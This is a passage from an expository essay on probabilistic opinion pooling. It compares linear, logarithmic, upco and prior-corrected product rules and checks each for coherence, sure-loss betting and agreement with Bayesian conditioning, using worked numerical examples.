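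The theorem covers only rules that work from the components' current probabilities, so there is no contradiction. Someone who met these components after the evidence would see (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) and have no reason to trust one more than the other. The reason to do so comes from the probabilities they gave the evidence beforehand, which can't be recovered from their beliefs after conditioning. Two components that had both given the evidence a probability of 1/2 could now hold these same two opinions. A composite that had trusted them equally would then be right to keep doing so and to give each possibility 1/2.

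Dietrich remarks that a linear pool violates Bayes' rule even if its weights depend on the members' current attitudes, unless one member's beliefs get all the weight. This is part of why his theorem on combining beliefs with values favours geometric pooling of beliefs, but the theorem doesn't count against a composite that keeps a record.

The record doesn't have to consist of weights. Russell and colleagues describe a rule that fixes a prior at the outset and conditions it on whatever all the members are certain of, ignoring the rest of their opinions. They suggest that this prior could be the average of the members' own priors. If it is, and everyone learns the evidence for certain, the composite has exactly the beliefs that learning weights would give it. It could store the mixture once and never consult its components again, since components that only condition on shared facts add no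 further information.

### The costs of each repair

Learning the weights from data assumes that one of the components is right. If none is, the weights still tend to concentrate on the component that has predicted best, even if a mixture would predict better. Suppose one component always gives heads a probability of 0.4, another always gives it 0.7, and the coin is fair. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the data are $(0.24/0.21)^{50}$, or nearly 800, times more probable under the first component than under the second. If the weights started equal, the first component now has more than 99.8% of the weight, and the composite's probability of heads is about 0.40. Fixed equal weights would have given 0.55, which is closer to the truth, and a fixed weight of one third on the second component would have given exactly 0.5.

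The concentration also makes a composite slow to adapt to change. If the coin started landing heads 70% of the time after those 100 flips, the weights would typically take about 36 more flips to become equal again. A component that gives zero probability to something that then happens loses its weight permanently, however well it predicts afterwards. Some statisticians have responded by making the weights more flexible, as Johnson and West (2018) do for linear pools in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis with Outcome-Dependent Pools*, using a framework that goes beyond standard Bayesian model mixing.

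The logarithmic pool has the opposite problem because its weights never shift toward the components that predict well. In the proof above, $Z_i$ is the probability that component *i* gave to the evidence. Learning weights depend on this number, but rescaling removes it. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of 0.4 and 0.7 is about 0.555, and it stays there after any number of flips. That is a better forecast than 0.40 if the coin is fair. But if the coin lands heads 40% of the time, the composite's forecast stays wrong, whereas learning weights would bring it to 0.40 within a few dozen flips.

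The weights therefore have to come from somewhere else. In *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023) review methods that choose them from the opinions alone, for example by making the merged distribution as spread out as possible or by keeping it close to the individual ones. These methods don't take into account how well each component has predicted. As an alternative, Carvalho and his co-authors put a probability distribution over the possible weights and update it on data. They find that this can work, although the data sometimes can't distinguish one set of weights from another. If two components have identical beliefs, for instance, no data can help determine how to divide the weight between them. The method also takes more computation, because the rescaling factor changes with the weights. Its merged belief is an average of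 many logarithmic pools, each weighted by how well it has predicted, so the composite is again using Bayesian model averaging, with sets of weights as the rival hypotheses.

The proof that the logarithmic pool commutes also assumed that every component uses the same $\lambda(s)$. That holds automatically if the evidence is a set of outcomes in the partition, as "anvils fail" is with Acme's four outcomes. Suppose instead that the board merges opinions only on whether exactly one factory will succeed. Both blocs give this probability 5/9, so the logarithmic pool does too, and the board buys the one-winner ticket. When anvils fail, the board merges opinions on whether balloons will fail, gets 1/2, and buys the hedge, which again gives the stockbroker a sure profit.

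Over the yes-or-no partition, the blocs assign different likelihoods to the anvil failure. If exactly one factory succeeds, the anvil bloc gives the anvil factory a 1/5 chance of being the one that fails, while the balloon bloc gives it 4/5. If both succeed or both fail, both blocs put the chance of an anvil failure at 1/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2/5 for the anvil bloc, whose probability that the ticket will pay falls from 5/9 to 1/3. For the balloon bloc the ratio is 8/5, and its probability rises from 5/9 to 2/3. So although both blocs heard the same report, it isn't shared evidence over this partition in the sense the proof needs.

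A coarse partition does no harm if each possibility in it fixes the probability of the evidence. If the possibilities are different biases of a coin, every component agrees on the probability of three heads in a row given each bias, so the logarithmic pool commutes with updating even though the partition doesn't include the flips. Otherwise, before merging, the composite has to split its possibilities until everything it might later learn is an event made up of them, which Stewart and Ojea Quintana note is possible under certain conditions. This takes four possibilities for two factories and more than a million for twenty. A composite with learning weights can merge opinions on only the question it faces, as long as each component also reports how probable it thought the evidence was.

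## Merging one question at a time

A composite with limited time or memory has good reason to merge beliefs only about the question it faces. Dividing the world finely enough to cover every question at once soon becomes impractical, and most of the resulting answers would be useless. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* that an expert committee may want the probability of a blizzard and the probability of an interest-rate rise without caring about "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise". The committee may not even be able to assess the combined event, since that requires a view on how the two are connected. But answers merged one question at a time may be incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could have produced all of them. This can happen even when each component's own answers are coherent.

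### Three tickets for ninety cents

Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true. Component 1 gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and component 2 gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The composite uses the logarithmic pool with equal weights and treats each possibility as a separate yes-or-no question. The components' odds on A are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of these odds is 2 to 3, which is a probability of 0.4. B also gets 0.4, by symmetry, and C keeps the 0.1 that both components give it.

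These three probabilities sum to 0.9. A bettor can therefore buy a $1 ticket on each possibility from the composite for 40, 40 and 10 cents, and collect a dollar whatever happens. The composite loses 10 cents even if it receives no new information, whereas the Acme board lost money only because of how it revised its beliefs.

When a logarithmic pool treats three or more possibilities as separate yes-or-no questions, its probabilities for "yes" always sum to less than one if the components disagree at all, assuming that every component has some weight and rules nothing out. The reason is that the geometric average of the components' probabilities for "not A" is at least as large as the sum of their geometric averages for B and for C. The two are equal only if the components divide "not A" between B and C in the same proportions. In this example, the geometric average for "not A" is 0.424,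 while those for B and C sum to 0.383. Each yes-or-no calculation therefore gives "no" too much weight. A bettor who buys one ticket on every possibility can never lose money, even without knowing what the components think.

Pooling over the whole partition removes this sure loss. The geometric averages are 0.283, 0.283 and 0.1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.425, 0.425 and 0.150.

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
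|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, one question at a time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic pool over the whole partition | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 | 1 |
| Linear pool, either way | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 |

But C has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, even though both components gave it 0.10. The components disagree so sharply about A and B that the geometric averages for those two are low, and rescaling the averages to sum to 1 raises all three, including C. If the composite had treated A and B as a single possibility, C would have stayed at 0.10. Elkin and Pettigrew give a milder example, in which two people agree that there is an even chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Treating heavy and light rain as separate possibilities raises the merged probability of no rain to slightly more than a half.

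A probability of 0.15 for C is hard to defend under either main interpretation of the components. If the components are rival hypotheses, each gives C a probability of 0.10. If they started from equal probabilities and hold independent evidence, multiplying gives C only about 0.06.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses a similar example against the logarithmic pool, with three experts whose merged answers come to 32.5% for each of three possibilities. One reader replied that the composite should rescale the answers once it knows that exactly one possibility is true. The post's author objected that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions someone had asked. The change would also be predictable, because asking about B and C separately can raise the probability of A but never lower it. The experts' disagreement about B and C therefore can't count as evidence for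 A, since a reasoner can't expect in advance that evidence will favour A whatever it turns out to be. A bettor could also exploit the change. In the two-component case, the bettor would buy a ticket on C for 10 cents when C is the only question, then ask about A and B separately and sell the ticket back for 15 cents.

The linear pool has neither problem. If each component's probabilities for A, B and C sum to one, so do the averages, and the averages also satisfy any other linear relation that every component satisfies. C gets 0.10 whether or not the composite distinguishes A from B.

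### Weights that vary by question

This protection depends on using the same weights for every question. A composite might vary them because its components have different specialties. Suppose component 1 is the better judge of A and component 2 of B, so the composite gives each a weight of 0.9 on its specialty. The composite's probability for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and its probability for B is the same. C stays at 0.10 whatever the weights are, because the components agree about it.

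The total is now 1.56, so the bettor sells tickets instead of buying them. The composite pays $1.56 for three tickets that together return $1. It loses 56 cents, more than five times its loss under logarithmic pooling.

Weights can also vary by accident, because a component with no opinion on a question effectively has no weight on it. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* notes that linear averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every query, which real experts often don't do. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two climate scientists considering three ranges of sea-level rise, exactly one of which will occur. Xia gives the lowest range 0.1 and the middle one 0.3, but states no opinion on the highest. Yoaav gives the middle range 0.5 and the highest 0.4, but states no opinion on the lowest. Averaging the available answers for each range gives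 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9 instead of 1.

Here the missing opinions follow from the stated ones. Xia's answers commit her to 0.6 for the highest range, and Yoaav's commit him to 0.1 for the lowest. Averaging the completed opinions gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. When a component's stated opinions don't settle the missing ones, the composite has to choose how to complete them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, rejects four other proposals and recommends completing each component's opinions in the most spread-out way that fits what it has stated before pooling them.

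A composite can give specialists extra weight and stay coherent if it consults them in sequence. For example, it could first set the probability of A at 0.73, then divide the remaining 0.27 between B and C. If A is false, component 1 gives B and C equal probability, while component 2 gives B a probability of 8/9. With a weight of 0.9 on component 2, B gets 85% of the remainder. The result is 0.73 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.04 for C. However, settling B first would swap the figures for A and B. Either order also lowers C to 0.04, even though both components give it 0.10.

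### Fixing one partition in advance

The most thorough fix is to choose one fine partition, pool over it once, and answer every question by adding up the pooled probabilities of the relevant cells. All the answers then come from a single distribution, so they are coherent under any of the pooling rules.

Dietrich and List note that $k$ logically independent events generate at least $2^{2^k}$ events in total, which is more than four billion when $k$ is five. A composite doesn't have to store a probability for every event, because it can calculate each one when needed by adding up the probabilities of the partition's entries. But the partition has $2^k$ entries, over a billion for thirty yes-or-no questions, and each component needs an opinion on every entry.

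There may also be no finest partition to use. Elkin and Pettigrew consider someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The number of raindrops, their size and temperature, and the water resistance of the person's shoes all affect how well the decision turns out. Nobody can list every combination of these factors, and the logarithmic pool's answers depend on how finely the list divides the possibilities.

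The pooled probabilities also depend on whether the composite splits every possibility in the same way. Suppose it splits C by the result of an unrelated coin toss but leaves A and B whole. If component 1 gives heads a probability of 0.8 and component 2 gives it 0.2, C falls from 0.150 to about 0.124. If the composite instead splits A, B and C by the same toss, and both components consider the toss independent of them, C stays at 0.150.

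The logarithmic pool can safely work one question at a time if every component treats the questions as independent of each other. Pooling each question separately and multiplying the results then gives exactly the same distribution as pooling over all the combinations. The Acme blocs treated their factories as independent, so with twenty factories the board could merge twenty pairs of opinions instead of pooling over about a million combinations. The shortcut fails if the blocs start to think that one factory's success affects another's.

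### Deriving some answers from others

A composite can merge opinions on a few basic events and calculate its other probabilities from the results. Dietrich and List (2017) call these basic events premises in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. The merged probability of a premise depends only on the components' probabilities for that premise. For example, a composite might merge opinions about rain and about heat, then calculate the probability of both together using an estimate of their correlation. It could get this estimate by merging the components' own estimates.

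The result depends on which possibilities the composite takes as premises. Using the logarithmic pool, it could take A and B as premises, give each 0.4, and leave 0.2 for C. Or it could take A and C as premises, give them 0.4 and 0.1, and leave 0.5 for B. Both sets of answers are coherent, but the possibility left until last gets all the probability missing from the yes-or-no answers. In the second version, B ends up more probable than A, although the components' opinions about A and B are mirror images.

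Dietrich and List accept that there is no purely formal way to decide which events are basic. One option is to count an event as basic if a natural language describes it with a simple sentence rather than a combination of sentences, but the answer then depends on the language.

Treating A, B and C all as premises seems most natural and would remove the arbitrary choice, but it would also rule out the logarithmic pool. Dietrich and List prove that if the premises include a partition of this kind, and the composite must be certain of any premise that all its components are certain of, then it must pool the premises linearly. The weights must also be the same for every premise, which rules out specialist weights.

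Coherent answers about the premises aren't enough if the composite can answer other questions in two ways. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine Bill and Sue pooling their beliefs about a biased coin and the weather. Bill gives heads a probability of 1/4 and rain 7/10, while Sue gives them 3/5 and 2/5. Both think the toss and the weather are independent.

Averaging gives heads 0.425 and rain 0.55, and multiplying these gives 0.234 for heads and rain together. But averaging Bill's and Sue's probabilities for the combined event gives 0.2075. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from the pair on each of the four combinations of toss and weather, at the lower of the two prices these methods give. The four tickets cost $947.50 in total, and exactly one of them will pay $1,000, so Bill and Sue are sure to lose $52.50.

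Elkin and Pettigrew take this as a reason to want a pooling rule that preserves agreement about independence. The example seems to support only the weaker conclusion that Bill and Sue should use one method throughout. The four probabilities sum to one whether they come from averaging or from multiplying, so Bill and Sue would be safe with either method and lose because they use both. Premise-based pooling avoids this loss if the composite never merges opinions on a derived question directly.

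### Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities

Another approach is to let the answers conflict and correct them afterwards. *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* does this for panels whose members judge overlapping sets of events, and looks for a coherent set of probabilities that best represents the panel's expertise. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to individuals. They asked college students for the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave coherent answers, but a search for the nearest coherent distribution found close approximations to their answers.

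Which answers are nearest depends on the measure of distance. For the answers of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, minimizing squared distance adds the same amount to each and gives 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133. Minimizing Kullback-Leibler divergence rescales them and gives 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111. Pooling over the whole partition gives a third result, 0.425, 0.425 and 0.150. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest a possible reason to prefer Kullback-Leibler divergence when the components are themselves incoherent. Over a partition, it gives the same result whether one corrects the components before merging them or corrects the merged answers afterwards, while squared distance generally doesn't.

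Correction can also make things worse when the original answers are badly wrong. The specialist weights gave 0.73, 0.73 and 0.10. The nearest coherent probabilities by squared distance are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the composite would become certain that C is false even though both components gave it a 10% chance. Conditioning could not undo that certainty. Rescaling would leave C at about 0.06.

The correction also depends on which questions the composite has considered. If C is the only question, there is nothing to correct and C stays at 0.10, but it rises once the composite also considers A and B. A bettor could still buy a ticket on C early and sell it back later for more. To prevent this, the composite has to either correct its answers to all the questions together before quoting any prices, or keep the prices it has already quoted and fit later answers around them. In the second case, the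 earliest answers become premises for the later ones, so the order of questions affects the result.

### Evidence about a coarse question

Coarse questions also cause trouble when components pass on evidence as likelihood ratios. The Acme blocs drew different ratios from the same anvil failure when the question was only whether exactly one factory would succeed, and *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* gives the general reason. If "not A" consists of B and C, the probability of evidence *E* given "not A" is

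$$P(E \mid \text{not } A) = \frac{P(B)\,P(E \mid B) + P(C)\,P(E \mid C)}{P(B) + P(C)}.$$

The likelihood of the evidence under "not A" is an average of its likelihoods under B and C, weighted by their priors, so the likelihood ratio for A against "not A" depends on those priors.

A reader of the post gave an example in which a coin may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. One component assigns probability 1/2 each to fair and two-headed, and another assigns 1/2 each to fair and two-tailed. They agree on the probability of "fair" until the coin lands heads, when the first lowers it to 1/3 and the second raises it to 1.

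Even a single reasoner's likelihood ratio can switch from favoring a hypothesis to counting against it as the reasoner's beliefs change. In another reader's example, someone rolls one, five or six 20-sided dice and announces the highest number. If the three options start out equally likely, hearing "20" raises the probability of five dice from 0.333 to 0.418, mainly because a 20 would be unlikely with only one die. If the person rolls the same number of dice again and announces another 20, the probability of five dice falls slightly, to 0.413. By then one die is improbable, so the main alternative is six dice, and a 20 is more likely with six dice than with five.

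*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* argues that this kind of lumping, rather than the logarithmic pool, explains the three-expert example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*. The example's author replied that the trouble comes from the experts' different beliefs about what is true if A is false, which a yes-or-no calculation ignores. These explanations are compatible, because lumping B and C together hides that difference. Some rules need the hidden information to merge current beliefs, but the linear pool can average probabilities for A without it.

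The safest solution is for components to report the likelihood of the evidence under each fine possibility, so the composite can combine these likelihoods using its own prior. If that takes too many resources, the post suggests approximating it with a simple average of the likelihoods in each lump, which assumes the lumped possibilities are equally probable.

### When nobody is betting

Most reasoners will never meet a bettor who asks about A, B and C and buys all three tickets. One might conclude that a composite can ignore sure-loss arguments and skip the computation.

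One reply is that the same losses can arise from ordinary decisions, without anyone trying to exploit the composite. Suppose it holds three contracts, one that pays $1 if A is true, one that pays $1 if B is true, and one that pays $1 if C is true. If it values them separately, at 40, 40 and 10 cents, it will give them all up for a guaranteed 95 cents, although together they guarantee a dollar. However, it makes this mistake only if it acts on all three answers without noticing how they are related. If only C ever affects its decisions, it loses nothing when its belief about C is incoherent with its beliefs about A and B.

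Another reply appeals to accuracy instead of money. Moving from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 to the nearest coherent probabilities by squared distance lowers the total squared error by 1/300 whichever possibility is true. So the composite could have known, without any evidence, that those probabilities would be more accurate. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (Steeger 2018) proves a general result of this kind for estimates of chances, in a mathematical framework that also covers quantum theory. The accuracy argument applies even to a composite that never makes a decision, as long as it is trying to be accurate.

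But the gain here is tiny compared with a total squared error of at least 0.53, and a composite with limited resources might reasonably decide that it isn't worth the effort. The accuracy argument also doesn't show that every coherent alternative is better. Pooling over the whole partition gives a slightly larger squared error than the incoherent answers if A or B is true, and a smaller one only if C is true. Even a reckless correction can improve accuracy. Replacing the specialists' 0.73, 0.73 and 0.10 with 0.5, 0.5 and 0 reduces the squared error whichever of A, B and C is true, but it leaves the composite unable to learn that C is true.

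A composite made of subagents with their own aims has more reason to worry, because the subagents can take the bettor's place. Under question-by-question pooling, nobody can change the merged probability of one event by adding or removing others, which Dietrich and List count as an advantage. A logarithmic pool over a changeable partition lacks this protection. A subagent that wants the composite to give C a higher probability could raise it from 0.10 to 0.15 by getting the composite to distinguish A from B, without offering evidence or changing any opinion.

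## When multiplying opinions follows from Bayes' theorem

All the rules so far turn the components' probabilities into a merged belief by a fixed formula. A composite can instead treat those probabilities as data, much as a doctor treats test results, and update on them by Bayes' theorem. Statisticians call a reasoner that does this supra-Bayesian. The part of the composite that does the merging needs a prior over the possibilities, and a model of how likely each combination of reports is if a given possibility is true. When the components report $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the merged belief is

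$$P(s \mid r_1, \dots, r_n) \propto P(s)\, P(r_1, \dots, r_n \mid s),$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to sum to one.

The model lets the merging part correct for a component's reporting habits. Suppose the merging part gives rain a prior probability of 0.2 and knows that one component announces "0.9" before 30% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the probability of rain only to 0.43. If the component announced "0.9" more often before dry days than before wet ones, the announcement would lower the probability of rain.

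*Learning from Others* (Bradley) and *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) both treat this method as the gold standard for a reasoner that has the required priors. A composite that follows it always conditions a single prior, so it can't fall for the Acme stockbroker's scheme, and its answers to different questions all come from one distribution. The remaining question is when a simple formula gives the same answer.

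### From a shared prior to a product

Suppose every component starts from the same prior *p*, which is also the merging part's prior, and component *i* then conditions on private evidence $E_i$. By Bayes' theorem its new probability for *s* is

$$P_i(s) = \frac{p(s)\, p(E_i \mid s)}{p(E_i)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(E_i \mid s) \propto \frac{P_i(s)}{p(s)}.$$

Dividing a component's current opinion by the prior therefore recovers the likelihoods of its evidence, up to a constant. The merging part receives only the report, but it doesn't need the evidence itself. Any evidence that would have produced the same report has likelihoods in the same proportions, so the likelihoods of the report are in those proportions too.

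If the pieces of evidence are also independent given each possibility, their likelihoods multiply:

$$P(s) \propto p(s) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_i(s)}{p(s)} = \frac{\prod_i P_i(s)}{p(s)^{\,n-1}}.$$

This is the prior-corrected product.

Suppose two components share a prior of 0.2 for some event, and each reports 0.5. Each has moved from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, so each has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Together the two pieces of evidence multiply the prior odds by 16, to 4:1, so the merged probability is 0.8. Both averages give 0.5, and so does the plain product, since even odds multiplied by even odds are still even.

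Counting cases confirms this. In this example, the event occurs in 200 of 1,000 cases. Each component runs its own test, which comes up positive in 80% of the cases where the event occurs and 20% of the others. Each test therefore gives 160 true positives and 160 false positives, so a component that sees a positive result reports 0.5. A component that sees a negative result reports about 0.06.

| Reports | Cases | Event occurs in | Prior-corrected product | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Plain product |
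|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 160 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.06 | 320 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 520 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

In the first and last rows, the right answer lies outside the range of the reports. Each component, knowing only its own result, allows for the chance that it was a fluke. A second independent result in the same direction makes that less likely. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this effect synergy, and argue that a pooling rule is worse if it can't produce it. The linear pool can't produce it here with any choice of weights, since every weighted average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5.

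The derivation also works when the components and the merging part start from different priors, as long as the merging part knows those priors. Bradley describes an investor who trusts an accountant's reading of a company's books but not the accountant's prior. If the accountant's probability that the company is sound rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the books have a likelihood ratio of 4. An investor who started at 0.2 should move to 0.5 rather than adopt the accountant's 0.8.

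### Evidence that each world settles

Baccelli and Stewart argue for the logarithmic pool from the same starting point. Their possibilities are complete worlds, each detailed enough to settle what every component will observe. The components share a prior that gives every world some probability. Each then learns a true fact from a publicly known list of possible facts and reports its probability for every world. The logarithmic pool of these reports then equals the shared prior conditioned on the components' combined evidence.

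One way to prove this uses two properties of the logarithmic pool. If all the components still hold the prior, the pool returns the prior. When one component learns a fact, the merged belief changes as if they had all learned it, as in the Acme case. So the components can learn their facts one at a time, and the merged belief conditions on each in turn. The weights don't affect the result. Even if the component with the most specific evidence has the smallest weight, every world it has ruled out gets probability zero in the merged belief.

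Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate the result with two tosses of a coin of unknown bias. One component sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Component 1, saw first toss | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Component 2, saw second toss | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
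| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Together the components know that the sequence was heads then tails, and the logarithmic pool gives that sequence probability 1. The linear pool gives two thirds of its probability to sequences that one of the components has ruled out. Baccelli and Stewart prove that, in their setting, a linear pool that gives every component some weight matches conditioning only when all the components have learned the same thing.

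The example also contains an extreme case of synergy. Before the tosses, the probability that they would differ was 1/3. Each component still gives that event probability 1/3 after seeing its own toss, but their combined evidence makes it certain. If the components had reported only on whether the tosses differ, both would have said 1/3 whatever they had seen, and no rule could have recovered the answer. Recovering it therefore depends largely on how detailed the reports are. Baccelli and Stewart find that synergy of this kind occurs exactly when no single component has all the group's evidence.

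Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that the result gives the logarithmic pool much support, for three reasons. One is that other rules do the same. The harmonic pool of two components gives each world a probability proportional to

$$\frac{P_1(s)\,P_2(s)}{P_1(s) + P_2(s)},$$

and it also equals conditioning on everyone's evidence. This isn't a coincidence. Conditioning leaves the ratios between surviving worlds unchanged, so all the components agree about those ratios, and most ways of averaging numbers that stand in the same ratios will preserve them. A rule that also vetoes the worlds that any component has ruled out will then get the right answer. The prior-corrected product does so too, because the components' evidence is trivially independent given a world that settles all of it.

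Their second objection is that the logarithmic pool can't separate a component's evidence from its prior. When components have different priors, logarithmic pooling amounts to pooling the priors and conditioning the result on the combined evidence. A composite, like Bradley's investor, might want a component's evidence without its prior.

The third objection seems the most damaging. If a component gives every world a positive prior probability, its reported probabilities are zero for exactly the worlds its evidence excludes. The merging part could use these zeros to condition its own prior and ignore every other number. Passing the evidence along directly would be easier still. Baccelli and Stewart concede that their test is easy to pass, but point out that the linear pool fails it. The result is better evidence against the linear pool than for the logarithmic one. Over coarser possibilities,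 such as the bias of the coin, the logarithmic pool understates the combined evidence and so no longer matches conditioning.

### Upco and the order of reports

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran and his co-authors propose a rule called upco, under which someone who hears a peer's probability for an event *E* updates by multiplying it by their own. *Combining Expert Judgments* had already proved, for a single expert and a continuous quantity, that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own prior.

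Upco gives the same result as conditioning on the peer's report if the report's likelihood ratio equals the peer's odds. For example, a report of 0.8 would have to be four times as likely if *E* is true as if it is false. In the derivation of the prior-corrected product, the likelihood ratio was the peer's odds divided by the peer's prior odds. This equals the peer's odds when the prior odds were even, so upco is right for peers who started from even odds.

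A merging part that starts at 0.2 and uses upco treats the two reports of 0.5 as neutral and stays at 0.2. That is correct if the components started at 0.5 and their evidence left them there, while the merging part had its own evidence that lowered its probability. If the components started at 0.2, the correct answer is 0.8.

A designer could make upco exact by having each component report what its evidence would support from even odds. In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed a similar rule for sensory experience, in which each experience multiplies the odds of some proposition by a fixed number. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that his procedure is formally the same as upco. The sensory system in effect supplies a probability based on the experience alone, and upco combines it with the person's prior opinion.

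*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) defends upco by asking what should happen when reports about different questions arrive one after another. Suppose two candidates, X and Y, are running for different seats. A reader gives 30% to both winning, 10% to only X, 20% to only Y and 40% to neither, so the reader is 40% confident that X will win and 50% confident that Y will. The reader then reads one column that puts X's chances at 80%, and another that puts Y's at 60%.

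After each column, the reader merges the two probabilities for that candidate, then adjusts everything else by Jeffrey conditioning. Jeffrey conditioning changes the probability that X wins but keeps fixed all probabilities conditional on X winning and all those conditional on X losing. It gives the same result as conditioning fully on the columnist's opinion if that opinion bears on other matters only through whether X wins.

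With upco, the reader multiplies the probability that both win by 0.8 × 0.6, the probability that only X wins by 0.8 × 0.4, and so on. The four outcomes end up in the ratio 18:4:3:4 whichever column the reader sees first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. With averaging, however, the reader's final probability that Y wins is 59% if they read the column about X first and 63% if they read it second.

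Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always avoids this problem and satisfies four other conditions. First, when one opinion is 0.5, raising the other must raise the result. Second, a small change in either opinion must not make the result jump. Third, swapping the two people's opinions must not change the result, which is reasonable only if they are equally competent and informed. Fourth, two opinions of 0.5 must merge to 0.5.

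They justify the last condition with the remark that two empty heads are no better than one. But a component can have evidence and still report 0.5. In the earlier example, each component reported 0.5 after a positive test, and together they supported 0.8. The theorem also considers only rules that work from the two current probabilities, which excludes the prior-corrected product, even though that rule is order-independent too. If the composite remembers the shared prior, each report multiplies the odds on its question by a fixed number, whenever it arrives. Order-independence is therefore a good reason to multiply rather than average, but it doesn't favour upco over the prior-corrected product.

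### When averaging is Bayesian

The linear pool can also follow from Bayes' theorem. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, consider a decision maker who has specified only the average report expected from each expert. If the updating formula must also satisfy a certain consistency condition, it is a weighted average of the decision maker's prior and the experts' reports. When the experts are independent given the truth, they derive a product formula instead.

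Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, works out what a listener must believe for averaging to be correct. Let the listener's prior for *S* be *r*, let the report be *q*, and let *g*(*q*) describe how likely the listener thought each report was beforehand. Conditioning on the report gives $wq + (1-w)r$ exactly when the likelihoods are

$$f(q \mid S) = g(q)\left[(1-w) + w\,\frac{q}{r}\right], \qquad f(q \mid \text{not } S) = g(q)\left[(1-w) + w\,\frac{1-q}{1-r}\right].$$

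These likelihoods describe a source that may be uninformative. With probability *w*, the listener should adopt the report as it stands, and with probability 1 − *w*, the report is unrelated to the truth. Reports of both kinds follow the same distribution, so the listener can't tell which kind it has received and averages the report with its prior. The same reasoning extends to several components if at most one of them is informative, as in the rival-hypotheses reading.

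Romeijn's own interpretation of *w* comes from voting. Suppose the listener expects the source to be nearly certain one way or the other. The weight is then the probability that the source will affirm *S* if it is true, minus the probability that it will affirm *S* if it is false. Romeijn suggests finding the weight by asking for the source's two error rates. If the source denies *S* 10% of the time when it is true and affirms it 20% of the time when it is false, the weight is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

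However, averaging also requires the listener's prior to equal the average report the listener expects. With those error rates, this holds only if the prior is 2/3, in which case both methods give 0.9 after a "yes". If the prior is 0.2, Bayes' theorem gives 0.53 after a "yes", while averaging with a weight of 0.7 gives 0.76. A component with fixed error rates therefore can't keep the same linear weight across questions with different priors.

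Bradley argues that averaging fails when several components share a prior but have different evidence, which is where pooling seems most useful. Each component knows more than the merging part, so if the merging part hears from only one, it should adopt that component's probability. Suppose component 1 reports 0.3 and component 2 reports 0. Component 2 has ruled the event out, so the merged probability must be 0, and an average gives 0 only if component 1 has no weight. If the reports are swapped, component 2 must have no weight, so no fixed weights work in both cases.

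The argument doesn't depend on zeros. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the two reports, and suppose component 1 reports *x*. Since *x* is the right probability given that report alone, the merged probability must average out at *x* over everything component 2 might say. A linear pool that gives both components some weight meets this condition only if component 2's report also averages out at *x*. By the same reasoning, component 1's report must average out at whatever component 2 says. It follows that $\mathbb{E}[R_1 R_2] = \mathbb{E}[R_1^2] = \mathbb{E}[R_2^2]$, and therefore

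$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1 - R_2)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[R_1^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[R_1 R_2] + \mathbb{E}[R_2^2] = 0.$$

So the two components must always give the same report, which leaves nothing to merge. Baccelli and Stewart note that Philip Dawid and Julia Mortera, who found a flaw in the proof of one of Bradley's theorems, still accept this conclusion and had proved it themselves.

Component 1 reports 0.5 in 320 of the 1,000 cases, and in half of those component 2 does too. The prior-corrected product gives 0.8 when both report 0.5 and 0.2 in the other half, which averages to 0.5, as it should. The linear pool gives 0.5 and 0.28, which averages to only 0.39, and the logarithmic pool averages 0.35. Bradley suggests that geometric averages in their usual form have the same problem when components report on a single event.

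Including the merging part's prior in the average, as Genest and Schervish's formula does, makes the result worse. With a prior of 0.2 and two reports of 0.5, an equal average is 0.4. Romeijn mentions a finding by Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Mortera that, when only the experts have new evidence, the decision maker's weight on their own opinion must be zero or negative. Romeijn calls this counterintuitive, but it makes sense if each report already contains the prior, which is also why the prior-corrected product divides by it.

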